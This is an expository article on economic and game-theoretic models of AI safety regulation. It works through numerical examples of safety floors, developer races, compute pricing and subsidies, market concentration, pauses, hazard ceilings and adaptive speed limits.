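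Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue at a cost of 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. If the regulator sets a floor for the specialist's finished product, the general-purpose developer can do nothing, let the specialist do all the work of meeting the floor, and still collect half the revenue. This is more profitable than investing when the floor is above 0.375, because half the floor then exceeds 0.1875.

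| Rule | General-purpose developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Floor of 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Floor of 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would have been without the rule. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, as long as the companies still release it. At a floor of 0.4, the general-purpose developer's profit rises slightly to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

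Laufer and colleagues proved in the version published in July 2026 that every game of this type with quadratic costs has some weak floor that backfires, provided that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies bargain over how to share revenue does not prevent this. A floor on the general-purpose developer alone never backfires, but floors on both companies can if they are too weak.

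High enough floors on both can leave everyone better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither company would invest that much without the rule, because each would bear the whole cost of its extra investment and receive only half the extra revenue. Under the rule, each can count on the other to invest too.

These results show that a floor can backfire, but they don't show that any existing law does, and the range of floors that backfire can be narrow. Competition between general-purpose developers might also shrink the effect, since specialists could choose a supplier that had invested more in safety. The closest historical parallel that Laufer and colleagues offer is from the early internet, when American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, but not its rival CompuServe, which did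 no moderation. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act partly out of concern that such rulings would discourage moderation. The parallel is loose because the courts penalised Prodigy for making an effort to moderate, whereas a weak floor lets a company avoid making an effort on safety.

Tsoy, whose supply-chain model does not produce backfiring, considers audits and fines instead. These measures raise investment in safety but make AI less profitable, which might slow its adoption. People would then use safer systems less, which would be the reverse of risk compensation.

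Treating safety as a single quality level also hides a problem that can arise even when a floor does not backfire. At a floor of 0.6, total safety is higher than without regulation, but the general-purpose developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.05. In the model, the two companies' work is interchangeable. Laufer points out in the Fast Company Middle East article that, in practice, a company that builds medical software on someone else's AI model cannot easily find the weaknesses it inherits. If the specialist mostly prevents everyday errors and the general-purpose developer mostly prevents rare disasters that could affect every product built on its model, the floor could make the worst accidents more likely even while making accidents less frequent overall.

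## Compute prices, subsidies and the number of developers

Regulators can also influence safety without setting a standard for it, by changing the price of computing power (compute), subsidising one developer but not its rivals, or encouraging developers to merge. Researchers study these policies with models of races between developers, most of which define safety as the probability of avoiding disaster. When two of these models give different results for a policy, the cause is often an assumption other than the definition of safety, such as what determines the winner or whose mistakes can cause a disaster.

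### The basic race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work extends. Each of *n* developers has a capability *x*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *x* − *s* builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between developers. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on safety.

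The equilibrium depends on what developers know. The three cases below have two developers, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5.

Suppose first that nobody knows any developer's capability, including their own. Both developers then choose the same safety level *s*. If one cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/1.5. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by *sε*/1.5. But it already wins half the time, and its wins are now riskier by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain equals the loss at *s* = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

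If each developer knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is *s* = *x*/2. A developer's score, *x* − *s*, is then *x*/2, so cutting safety by *ε* lets it overtake rivals whose capability is up to 2*ε* higher. This raises its chance of winning by 2*ε*/1.5, and each win is again worth *s*. The cut also makes each win worth *ε* less, which lowers the developer's expected payoff by *ε* times its existing chance of winning, *x*/1.5. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *x*/2. The more capable developer always wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent.

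If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap *Δ* between the leader and the laggard. The laggard wins only if it chooses a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. It gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can win with any safety above zero. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety to *Δ* if the gap is less than 1, but can choose full safety if the gap is 1 or more. The leader's safety then averages 0.48, and the risk is 52 percent.

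For other values, the three solutions are *μ*/(*en*), *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) and *Δ*/*e*, and safety never exceeds 1. The table shows the risk of disaster in several settings.

| Setting | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| Two developers, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1.5 | 0 | 33 percent | 30 percent |
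| Two developers, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0 | 8 percent | 23 percent |
| Five developers, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 70 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |

Developers who know only their own capability take large risks when that capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if every developer is weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, which remain fairly common even when *μ* is large. This is why public information does so much worse in the third row. It does slightly better in the second row, where there is less enmity.

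Adding developers usually raises the risk, but not always. When *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5 and each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Every disaster in this model is the same size, so most other definitions of safety would not change the rankings. Defining safety by variance would change them, because variance is the same for a 75 percent risk of disaster as for a 25 percent risk. By that definition, five developers who know their own capabilities would be exactly as safe as two who know nothing about anyone's capabilities.

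### What developers know about their rivals

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities is a hazard. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that publishing it often makes a race safer. They kept the same definition of safety, the probability that the winner avoids disaster, and changed the contest. In their model, a lead in performance raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A developer that leads by *k* wins with probability

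1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time when *m* = 2 and 99 percent of the time when *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Two rivals who know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest lead decides the race. As luck matters more, cutting corners gains them less, and they become more careful faster than developers who know only their own capability. For these values of enmity and *μ*, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent with either kind of information, so a small change to the contest could change which kind is safer.

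Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and see more reason for secrecy near the end. A regulator would struggle to apply this to AI, because the critical value of 6 depends on the model's units of performance, and nobody knows how to convert a real lead into those units.

Their historical examples show the two effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close rival and set off the Space Race. These cases help show when countries speed up, but they provide little evidence of how much speed adds to the risk of disaster.

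A regulator could instead make public whether a developer has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Stopping ends the risk from further development, and both firms keep earning from what they have built. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still. If the firms can immediately see each other stop, neither continues once the hazard exceeds 3 percent a month. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. The technology still advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

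If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. But when each firm only moderately trusts the other to be rational, faster detection can at first make early stopping unstable, because each would rather wait until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection makes early stopping stable again.

Gan considers having labs publish their capability research. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would raise a danger that all of them face. In Gan's full-speed scenario with three labs, this slows them to the pace they would choose jointly, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 6 percent. Real releases would achieve less, because they come with a delay and labs keep some findings private. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

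These models reach different conclusions about openness because they differ in how the contest works and in what becomes public (a developer's capability, its decision to stop or its research). The definition of safety doesn't explain the difference, since all of them measure safety as the probability of avoiding one kind of disaster.

### How the price of compute affects safety

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute at a price *r* per unit and divide it between safety, *X*ₛ, and performance, *X*ₚ. Performance and safety are

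*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*).

*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly results grow with compute. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. *θ* can be low or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which customers might not buy unless it is safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. As in Jensen's earlier example, *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster. If nobody causes a disaster, the winner receives 1 and the others receive nothing. If somebody does, every developer loses *d*. All of them also pay for their compute.

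The first of the paper's four claims concerns a single price for identical developers: dearer compute makes disaster less likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) *X*ₛ^*α* *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*).

If a price rise makes a developer halve both inputs, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(*θβ* − *α*). Safety therefore falls when *θβ* is less than *α*, but rises when *θβ* is greater, because the lower performance then increases safety more than the smaller safety budget reduces it.

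This explains the rule but does not prove it, because developers need not cut both inputs in the same proportion. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they computed equilibria for a finite set of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. They describe all four claims as robust observations, not strict mathematical results. The claim about a single price held whether every developer could cause a disaster or only the winner could.

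The rule also depends on defining safety as a probability. Suppose, in an illustration that is not from the paper, that the outcome is +*p* or −*p*, as in Jensen's one-developer example. A more capable system then does more harm when it fails. Let *α* = *β* = *θ* = 0.5, and let *s* start at 9 and *p* at 10. Since *θ* is below *α*/*β*, more expensive compute is harmful under the rule. A price rise that halves both inputs lowers *s* to about 7.6 and *p* to about 7.1.

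| Measure | Before the price rise | After the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10 percent | 11.7 percent |
| Expected loss from disaster | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Variance | 36 | 20.6 |
| Average loss in the worst 1 percent | 10 | 7.1 |
| Largest possible loss | 10 | 7.1 |
| Mean outcome | 8 | 5.4 |

The price rise makes disaster more likely, but it lowers the expected loss by about 17 percent and improves the other three measures of safety by more. It also reduces the mean outcome by about a third, so a public that cared only about the average outcome would oppose it.

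The illustration leads to a different rule. If disasters are rare and their size is proportional to performance, the expected loss is roughly proportional to *p*/*s*. Halving both inputs then lowers the expected loss whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* − 1. If safety and performance scale equally well with compute, any positive *θ* is enough, whereas the original rule requires *θ* above 1. If harm grew with the square of performance, the threshold would be *α*/*β* − 2. A regulator concerned only with extinction should keep the original rule, because greater performance cannot make extinction worse.

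Better algorithms raise the same issue. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, Jensen considered a version of the model where performance does not affect the cost of safety, and made performance cheaper to produce for both developers. Both built more capable systems, but the probability of disaster did not change. If harm grows with performance, though, any disaster would be larger.

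The policy choice therefore depends on *θ* and on how harm grows with performance. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models get larger. But a model's tendency to give harmless answers is weak evidence of how hard a much more capable system would be to control.

### Which developer to subsidise

In the remaining claims, the regulator can charge developers different prices. The second claim is that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the regulator wishes, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. With nearly free compute, the subsidized developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can instead make disaster more likely.

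This claim assumes that the prize for winning has a fixed value. It no longer strictly holds if developers also value performance for its own sake. The claim also concerns only the probability of disaster. A developer with nearly free compute might build a far more capable system, whose failures would be rarer but could be larger.

The effect of smaller subsidies depends heavily on how the developers' risks combine. If any developer can cause a disaster, the probability of a safe outcome is the product of each developer's probability of being safe. If only the winner can, it is the average of those probabilities, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

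Suppose the leader is 90 percent safe and wins 80 percent of the time, while the laggard is 50 percent safe. Subsidizing the leader raises its chance of winning to 90 percent, and the laggard responds by cutting its safety to about 33 percent.

| Who can cause a disaster | Safe outcome before the subsidy | Safe outcome after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer | 45 percent | 30 percent |
| Only the winner | 82 percent | 84 percent |

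The developers behave the same way in both rows. The subsidy fails in the top row because the laggard's recklessness endangers everyone, but it succeeds in the bottom row because the laggard rarely wins.

The third claim compares subsidising the more productive developer, which is better at turning compute into performance, with subsidising its rival. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer whenever *θ* is above −1, which covers every case in which performance makes safety harder. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive developer is safer when *θ* is low, because narrowing the gap keeps both developers careful. When *θ* is high enough, subsidising the more productive developer is again safer, although in the paper's example with high *θ*, giving no subsidy was safest.

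The fourth claim is that if developers disagree enough about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the regulator should subsidise the developer that thinks safety is harder. This fails if any developer can cause a disaster, and it can also fail if the disagreement is small.

A developer might instead be cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising this kind of cautious developer is often worse than subsidising its rival. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, where any developer can cause a disaster, Jensen finds that the cautious developer should usually pay more for compute, in one example even though it is also better at producing safety. This is because the cautious developer cuts safety less than its rival would when compute becomes more expensive, and a rival that pays more tends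 to take more risks to keep up. Exceptions include cases where the cautious developer is less efficient at safety work and *θ* is low.

A regulator that wants to help "the responsible developer" therefore needs to know why that developer is cautious and whether its rivals could cause a disaster without winning the race. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster seems too optimistic for AI, because several developers already deploy powerful systems, and a dangerous system can still do harm when a rival has a better one.

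### One developer or ten

How risks combine also determines whether a market with fewer developers is safer. The table compares one developer that has a 5 percent chance of failure with ten that each have the same chance. In this comparison, failure by the single developer does 100 units of harm.

| Market | Chance of no failure | Expected loss | Variance | Average loss in the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
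| One developer | 95 percent | 5 | 475 | 100 |
| Ten independent developers, any failure ruins everyone | 60 percent | 40 | 2,403 | 100 |
| Ten independent developers, each failure does 10 units of harm | 60 percent | 5 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Ten developers with the same flaw, each failure does 10 units of harm | 95 percent | 5 | 475 | 100 |

If any failure ruins everyone, having ten developers is far more dangerous than having one. If the ten fail independently and each failure does a tenth of the harm, the expected loss is the same as with one developer and the variance is ten times lower. The chance that nobody fails is still only 60 percent, so a regulator who counts every failure as a disaster would prefer one developer. A regulator who counts only the loss of all 100 units would strongly prefer ten, because the chance that all ten fail is about one in 10 trillion.

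A shared flaw removes this advantage, as the last row shows. Breaking up a large developer therefore reduces tail risk only if the new companies' systems fail for different reasons and no single failure can harm everyone. The first condition is hard to meet when companies copy one another's methods, and the second does not hold for an AI that could escape human control.

The comparison also assumes that each developer keeps the same 5 percent chance of failure, but the number of developers can change how careful they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined what happens when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. In their no-information case, with enmity of 1, *μ* = 1.5 and a race that the developer with the higher score always wins, the risk is 25 percent if only the winner's safety counts and 62.5 percent if both developers' safety counts equally. In the second case, each developer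 gets only half the benefit of its own caution, so it chooses half as much safety.

Gan separates this change in behaviour from the extra danger that another lab adds directly. In the main version of the model, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. The probability of catastrophe still rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because labs race harder when there are more of them. Each lab then considers a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to win business from.

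In the other version, every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then slow down as their number grows, because each one takes into account a larger part of the total danger than it would in the main version. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Both versions favour fewer labs, but they define safety as the probability of a single shared catastrophe, so they leave out the advantage ten developers have when failures are small and independent.

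Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk of doom, because the firms shift resources from safety towards speed. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it raises the conditional risk of doom on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. A tax on compute could therefore lower that conditional risk in one market and raise it in another, even with the same definition of safety.

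### When the size of the disaster affects the race

Some analysts avoid putting a number on safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a payoff table and warn readers to give little weight to anything except the order of the numbers. The order is enough to show that racing would be each side's best choice whatever the other did, a view they go on to reject. Evaluating a policy that makes disasters rarer but larger also requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, which the order doesn't show.

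Other recent models have a separate parameter for severity, but it affects behaviour in only some of them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared harm *D* has no effect on when the two developers deploy. A larger *D* still makes deployment worse for both, so they deploy at an expected loss in more situations. The paper calls this set the suicide region.

The paper finds that making the deploying developer alone liable for 2*D*, the combined harm to both developers, would eliminate the region. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser would also work. Sharing the prize looks more practical for the largest disasters, since no developer could pay for them afterwards.

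*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that helps labs share compute and data. The broker charges a fee calculated to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. Setting the fee requires both a probability of catastrophe and a monetary value for it. The model assumes that labs gain much more from sharing than they pay, so they share despite the fee. The fee can therefore match the added expected harm without preventing it. The paper instead argues that the broker improves safety because cooperation shrinks the suicide region over time.

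*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that severity can determine whether countries race at all. Two states each choose to pause, which is perfectly safe, or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The severity of the catastrophe, *C*, is set separately from this risk and measured relative to the benefit of winning safely. Severity matters here because the two states can avoid the catastrophe altogether if both pause, whereas in the suicide region a developer that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway.

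For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Racing also remains stable until *C* reaches about 8.9, so between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold for a stable pause falls to about 0.8.

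A containment measure could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the states are pausing with *C* = 2, and new emergency plans reduce it to 1.5. Each state would now prefer to race even if the other paused, and if both raced, the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 15 percent. The plans would improve safety if it were defined as a limit on the harm from a catastrophe, because that harm falls by a quarter, but would reduce safety if it were defined as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe.

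## Pauses, hazard ceilings and deadlines

Slowing AI development gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs any danger from systems that already exist. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains this trade-off using Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that an asteroid might hit, and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and does not accumulate with time.

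### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In a model where capability rises gradually, state hazard is the danger per month spent at a capability level, and step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. Let capability *F* run from 0 to 1, with state hazard *h*(*F*) and step hazard *k*(*F*). If nobody does any safety research, the total hazard is

*H* = ∫₀¹ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫₀¹ *k*(*F*) d*F*,

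where *t*′(*F*) is the time spent per unit of capability. Speed affects only the first integral. Going half as fast doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so without safety research a slower pace can only add danger.

Suppose a project takes 10 months at full speed, with the same hazard every month and a 22 percent chance of catastrophe overall. The table shows what happens if it takes 20 months instead.

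| Share of the danger that is state hazard | Chance of catastrophe at half speed, with no safety research | Monthly cut in hazard that makes half speed safer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 percent | Any cut |
| 20 percent | 26 percent | More than 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 31 percent | More than 10 percent |
| All | 39 percent | No cut is enough |

The result in the last row depends on every capability level being equally dangerous. If later systems are much more dangerous than early ones, slowing down can help even when all the danger is state hazard, because safety research has more time to work before the most dangerous systems arrive.

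In Jones's growth models, not using AI carries no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the case where some risky technology already exists, so stagnation is also dangerous. Faster growth can then lower total risk by bringing forward technical solutions and by making society richer and more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high.

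A passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) gives two exceptions: permanent stagnation avoids the most advanced experiments altogether, and faster growth raises step risk if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also made an exception for extreme policy failures. That version concerns an acceleration of technology in every sector at once, so it is weaker evidence about a policy that slows AI capability while safety research continues.

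### A ceiling and a deadline together

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds safety research to this accounting. The hazard at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*]e^(−*S*),

where *Ḟ* is the pace of capability gains and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of ln 2 to *S* halves the hazard of the current system and every later one. The regulator wants to promise two things: a ceiling on the monthly hazard, and a deadline that limits how late any capability may arrive compared with full speed. The deadline stands for the time a rival would need to catch up. Whether it can keep both depends on how productive safety research is, which, as noted earlier, nobody has measured.

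Gan takes the main numbers, including the 75 percent chance of catastrophe (an irreversible AI takeover) at full speed, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In this scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and regulation based on risk assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. The scenario has three leading companies, and China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

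To turn the 40 percent into a rate of learning, Gan assumes the regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start. Under that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. In the same scenario, the danger is split evenly between state and step hazard, and computing power doubles every six months.

The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent per company. The minimum time needed to meet it follows in a few steps:

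1. With no safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it by that factor takes ln 57, or about 4.05 units of knowledge, which is 5.8 halvings.
3. Putting all computing power into safety research is 20 times the usual share, but diminishing returns mean that it speeds up learning only 2.74 times, to about 0.236 units a month.
4. Learning enough therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
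5. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

A productivity of 0.57 times the fitted value would not be enough in practice, because a developer that uses all its computing power for safety research never builds the final system. Gan therefore considers a policy in which the developer does only safety research for the first year. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original schedule a year late, using 12.5 percent of its computing power for capability research instead of 50 percent and the rest for safety research. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Gan's results do not settle whether the developer can keep both promises under any policy when productivity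 is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value.

At the fitted research productivity, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. If productivity were only 0.69, the policy would leave an 8 percent chance, and full speed would be more dangerous too.

Customers get no service until month 30, so they lose all of the value from the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of initial learning would be enough. Customers would then lose about half of the value from the first two years and 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

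### How far to trust the numbers

These inputs are judgments rather than measurements. AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment would be. Gan points out that the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent risk that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The survey medians for AI researchers given earlier are lower still.

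Gan finds the same two productivity bounds when full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. With full-speed risk at 25 percent and the ceiling still at 0.0492, the lower bound would drop from 0.57 to about 0.35. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months changes the bounds only to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers then lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

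The division of computing power is also uncertain. In the scenario, customers get 45 percent of it, but Gan reports in a companion paper that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of the lab's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

The most fragile assumption is probably that knowledge gained from early systems is just as useful for protecting later ones. If half of it stops being useful as capability rises, the learn-first policy needs a research productivity of 1.07, so it would fail even if the lower fitted value were right. Nobody knows how well today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems.

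### Monthly ceilings and total budgets

A ceiling on monthly hazard differs from a limit on total risk because hazard accumulates. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a cumulative hazard of 1.476, which corresponds to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A developer could obey the ceiling every month and still be slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that went at full speed.

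The two promises can also rank projects in opposite orders. Suppose one project has a hazard of 0.04 a month for 30 months. It never exceeds the ceiling, but its total risk is 70 percent. Another has a hazard of 0.001 a month for 29 months and 0.08 in the last month. It exceeds the ceiling, but its total risk is only 10 percent, so it is far safer if safety means the probability of avoiding disaster. A monthly ceiling is a chance constraint applied to each month separately, so, like a VaR limit on individual developers, it does not by itself limit total risk.

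The same problem affects the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent per company per month. With three companies, that allows a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, close to the group's target of 40 percent. Over 30 months it allows 59 percent. A regulator who slows development without lowering the monthly limit therefore permits more total risk.

A budget for total risk avoids this. Keeping the risk over 30 months to 10 percent would require an average hazard of about 0.0035 a month, a fourteenth of Gan's ceiling. But a budget lets developers leave most of the risk until the end, when the regulator has the least time to react, and checking compliance requires a forecast of the hazard over the whole period. A regulator could sensibly use both a ceiling and a budget.

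### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

A hazard ceiling fixes the monthly danger and lets the delay vary, so the developer has to wait longer before each advance if safety research turns out to be weak. Rules that set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers determine how fast capability grows. Every system then arrives on the same date whether or not the research works, but the risk varies.

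Gan simulates a developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and compares it with two rules that fix how computing power is used. Each rule delays development by about a year at the fitted productivity. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and the table gives the change from that level.

| Rule | Delay at fitted productivity | Change in risk | Delay at a quarter of that productivity | Change in risk |
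|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.0492 a month | 12 months | −10.5 points | 52 months | +20.1 points |
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | 12 months | −58.6 points | 12 months | −15.3 points |
| Pause near the start, with freed computing power going to safety | 12 months | −54.8 points | 12 months | −20.5 points |

Even at the fitted productivity, the developer that runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling leaves a risk of 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the learn-first policy under the same ceiling. This developer does not reach the ceiling until month 13, so it misses the chance to learn early, when learning would lower the risk in all later months. If research is weak, it spends years just under the ceiling while the risk accumulates.

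In these results, full-speed risk stays at 75 percent at every level of research productivity. The ceiling would look better if less productive research also made full speed more dangerous. At half the fitted productivity, it would then lower the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent, but the delay would be nearly 33 months.

In the extreme case where research produces nothing, minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because development takes 30 months instead of 18 and the extra time adds only state hazard. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 percentage points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then moves through the most dangerous levels faster and finishes only about 5 months late. The wait adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the faster development afterwards reduces it by 0.201.

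The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, when the system the developer holds is already dangerous. It also depends on step hazard being no worse at higher speed. Step hazard makes up half of the full-speed total, so the benefit would disappear if rushing after the pause raised step hazard by about a quarter. Many people who worry about pauses expect a burst of reckless progress afterwards, driven by computing power that built up while development stopped.

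### Early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff period, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful as research assistants. Gan's model can test this. A short pause is worth

*mA* − *w*

per month, where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come and *w* is the hazard of standing still. At the start, with research at its usual share, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. It falls as the remaining hazard shrinks and the current system becomes more dangerous, and it turns negative at month 15.9.

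Learning first remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is noticeably better only if half of the early knowledge is also lost. In that case, the best 12-month pause starts at month 9.2 and lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 points for a pause at the start.

In that case, a monthly ceiling can increase total risk. Suppose the ceiling is 0.15 a month. A pause that starts at month 9.2 leaves too little protection for the final systems, so the hazard later exceeds the ceiling. The earliest pause that satisfies the ceiling starts at month 13.5 and lowers total risk by only 43.2 points. Among these pauses, a regulator who defines safety as a low hazard every month would choose one with 4.7 points more total risk than a regulator who considers only the total would choose.

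### Speed limits when the developer knows more

Gan assumes that the developer follows the rule. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a developer that chooses its own pace, knows at least as much as the regulator, and is keener on risky technology than society is. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer cannot reverse its release. People learn about it by using it more widely and by waiting.

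Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst case, whatever the developer might learn and however keen it is. The answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date, which the regulator adjusts as its own information changes. In outline, the argument is:

1. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path delivers.
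2. The regulator sets the cap along that path. A developer that keeps to the cap delivers exactly this amount.
3. A developer goes slower only if it has learned something bad or wants to wait for more news. Society is more cautious than the developer, so it gains from the slower pace as well.

A small example shows why a tax can do worse. Society thinks a technology is equally likely to be good or bad.

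| Payoff if the technology is good or bad | Limited release | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Society | +4 or −2 | +10 or −20 |
| Developer | +4 or −0.5 | +10 or −5 |

A limited release is worth 1 to society on average, and a full release is worth −5, but the developer prefers a full release. A cap at limited release solves the problem, and so does a tax of 0.8 on full release, as long as the developer has no further information.

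But suppose the developer first runs a private test, which has equal odds of showing a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance that the technology is good. If the test shows 60 percent, the developer pays the tax and releases fully, and society loses 2 on average. Averaged over both results, society loses 0.8 under the tax and gains 1 under the cap.

In the earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this problem weak optimism and show that it can make the worst case arbitrarily bad under a simple tax. This is a realistic worry for AI because a long run without disasters makes developers more confident, even if the disasters that matter are rare.

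The speed limit also holds back a developer that has good private evidence of safety. The regulator can raise the cap only when it learns this for itself. The result covers a single developer, so it does not show what a speed limit would do in a race between developers.

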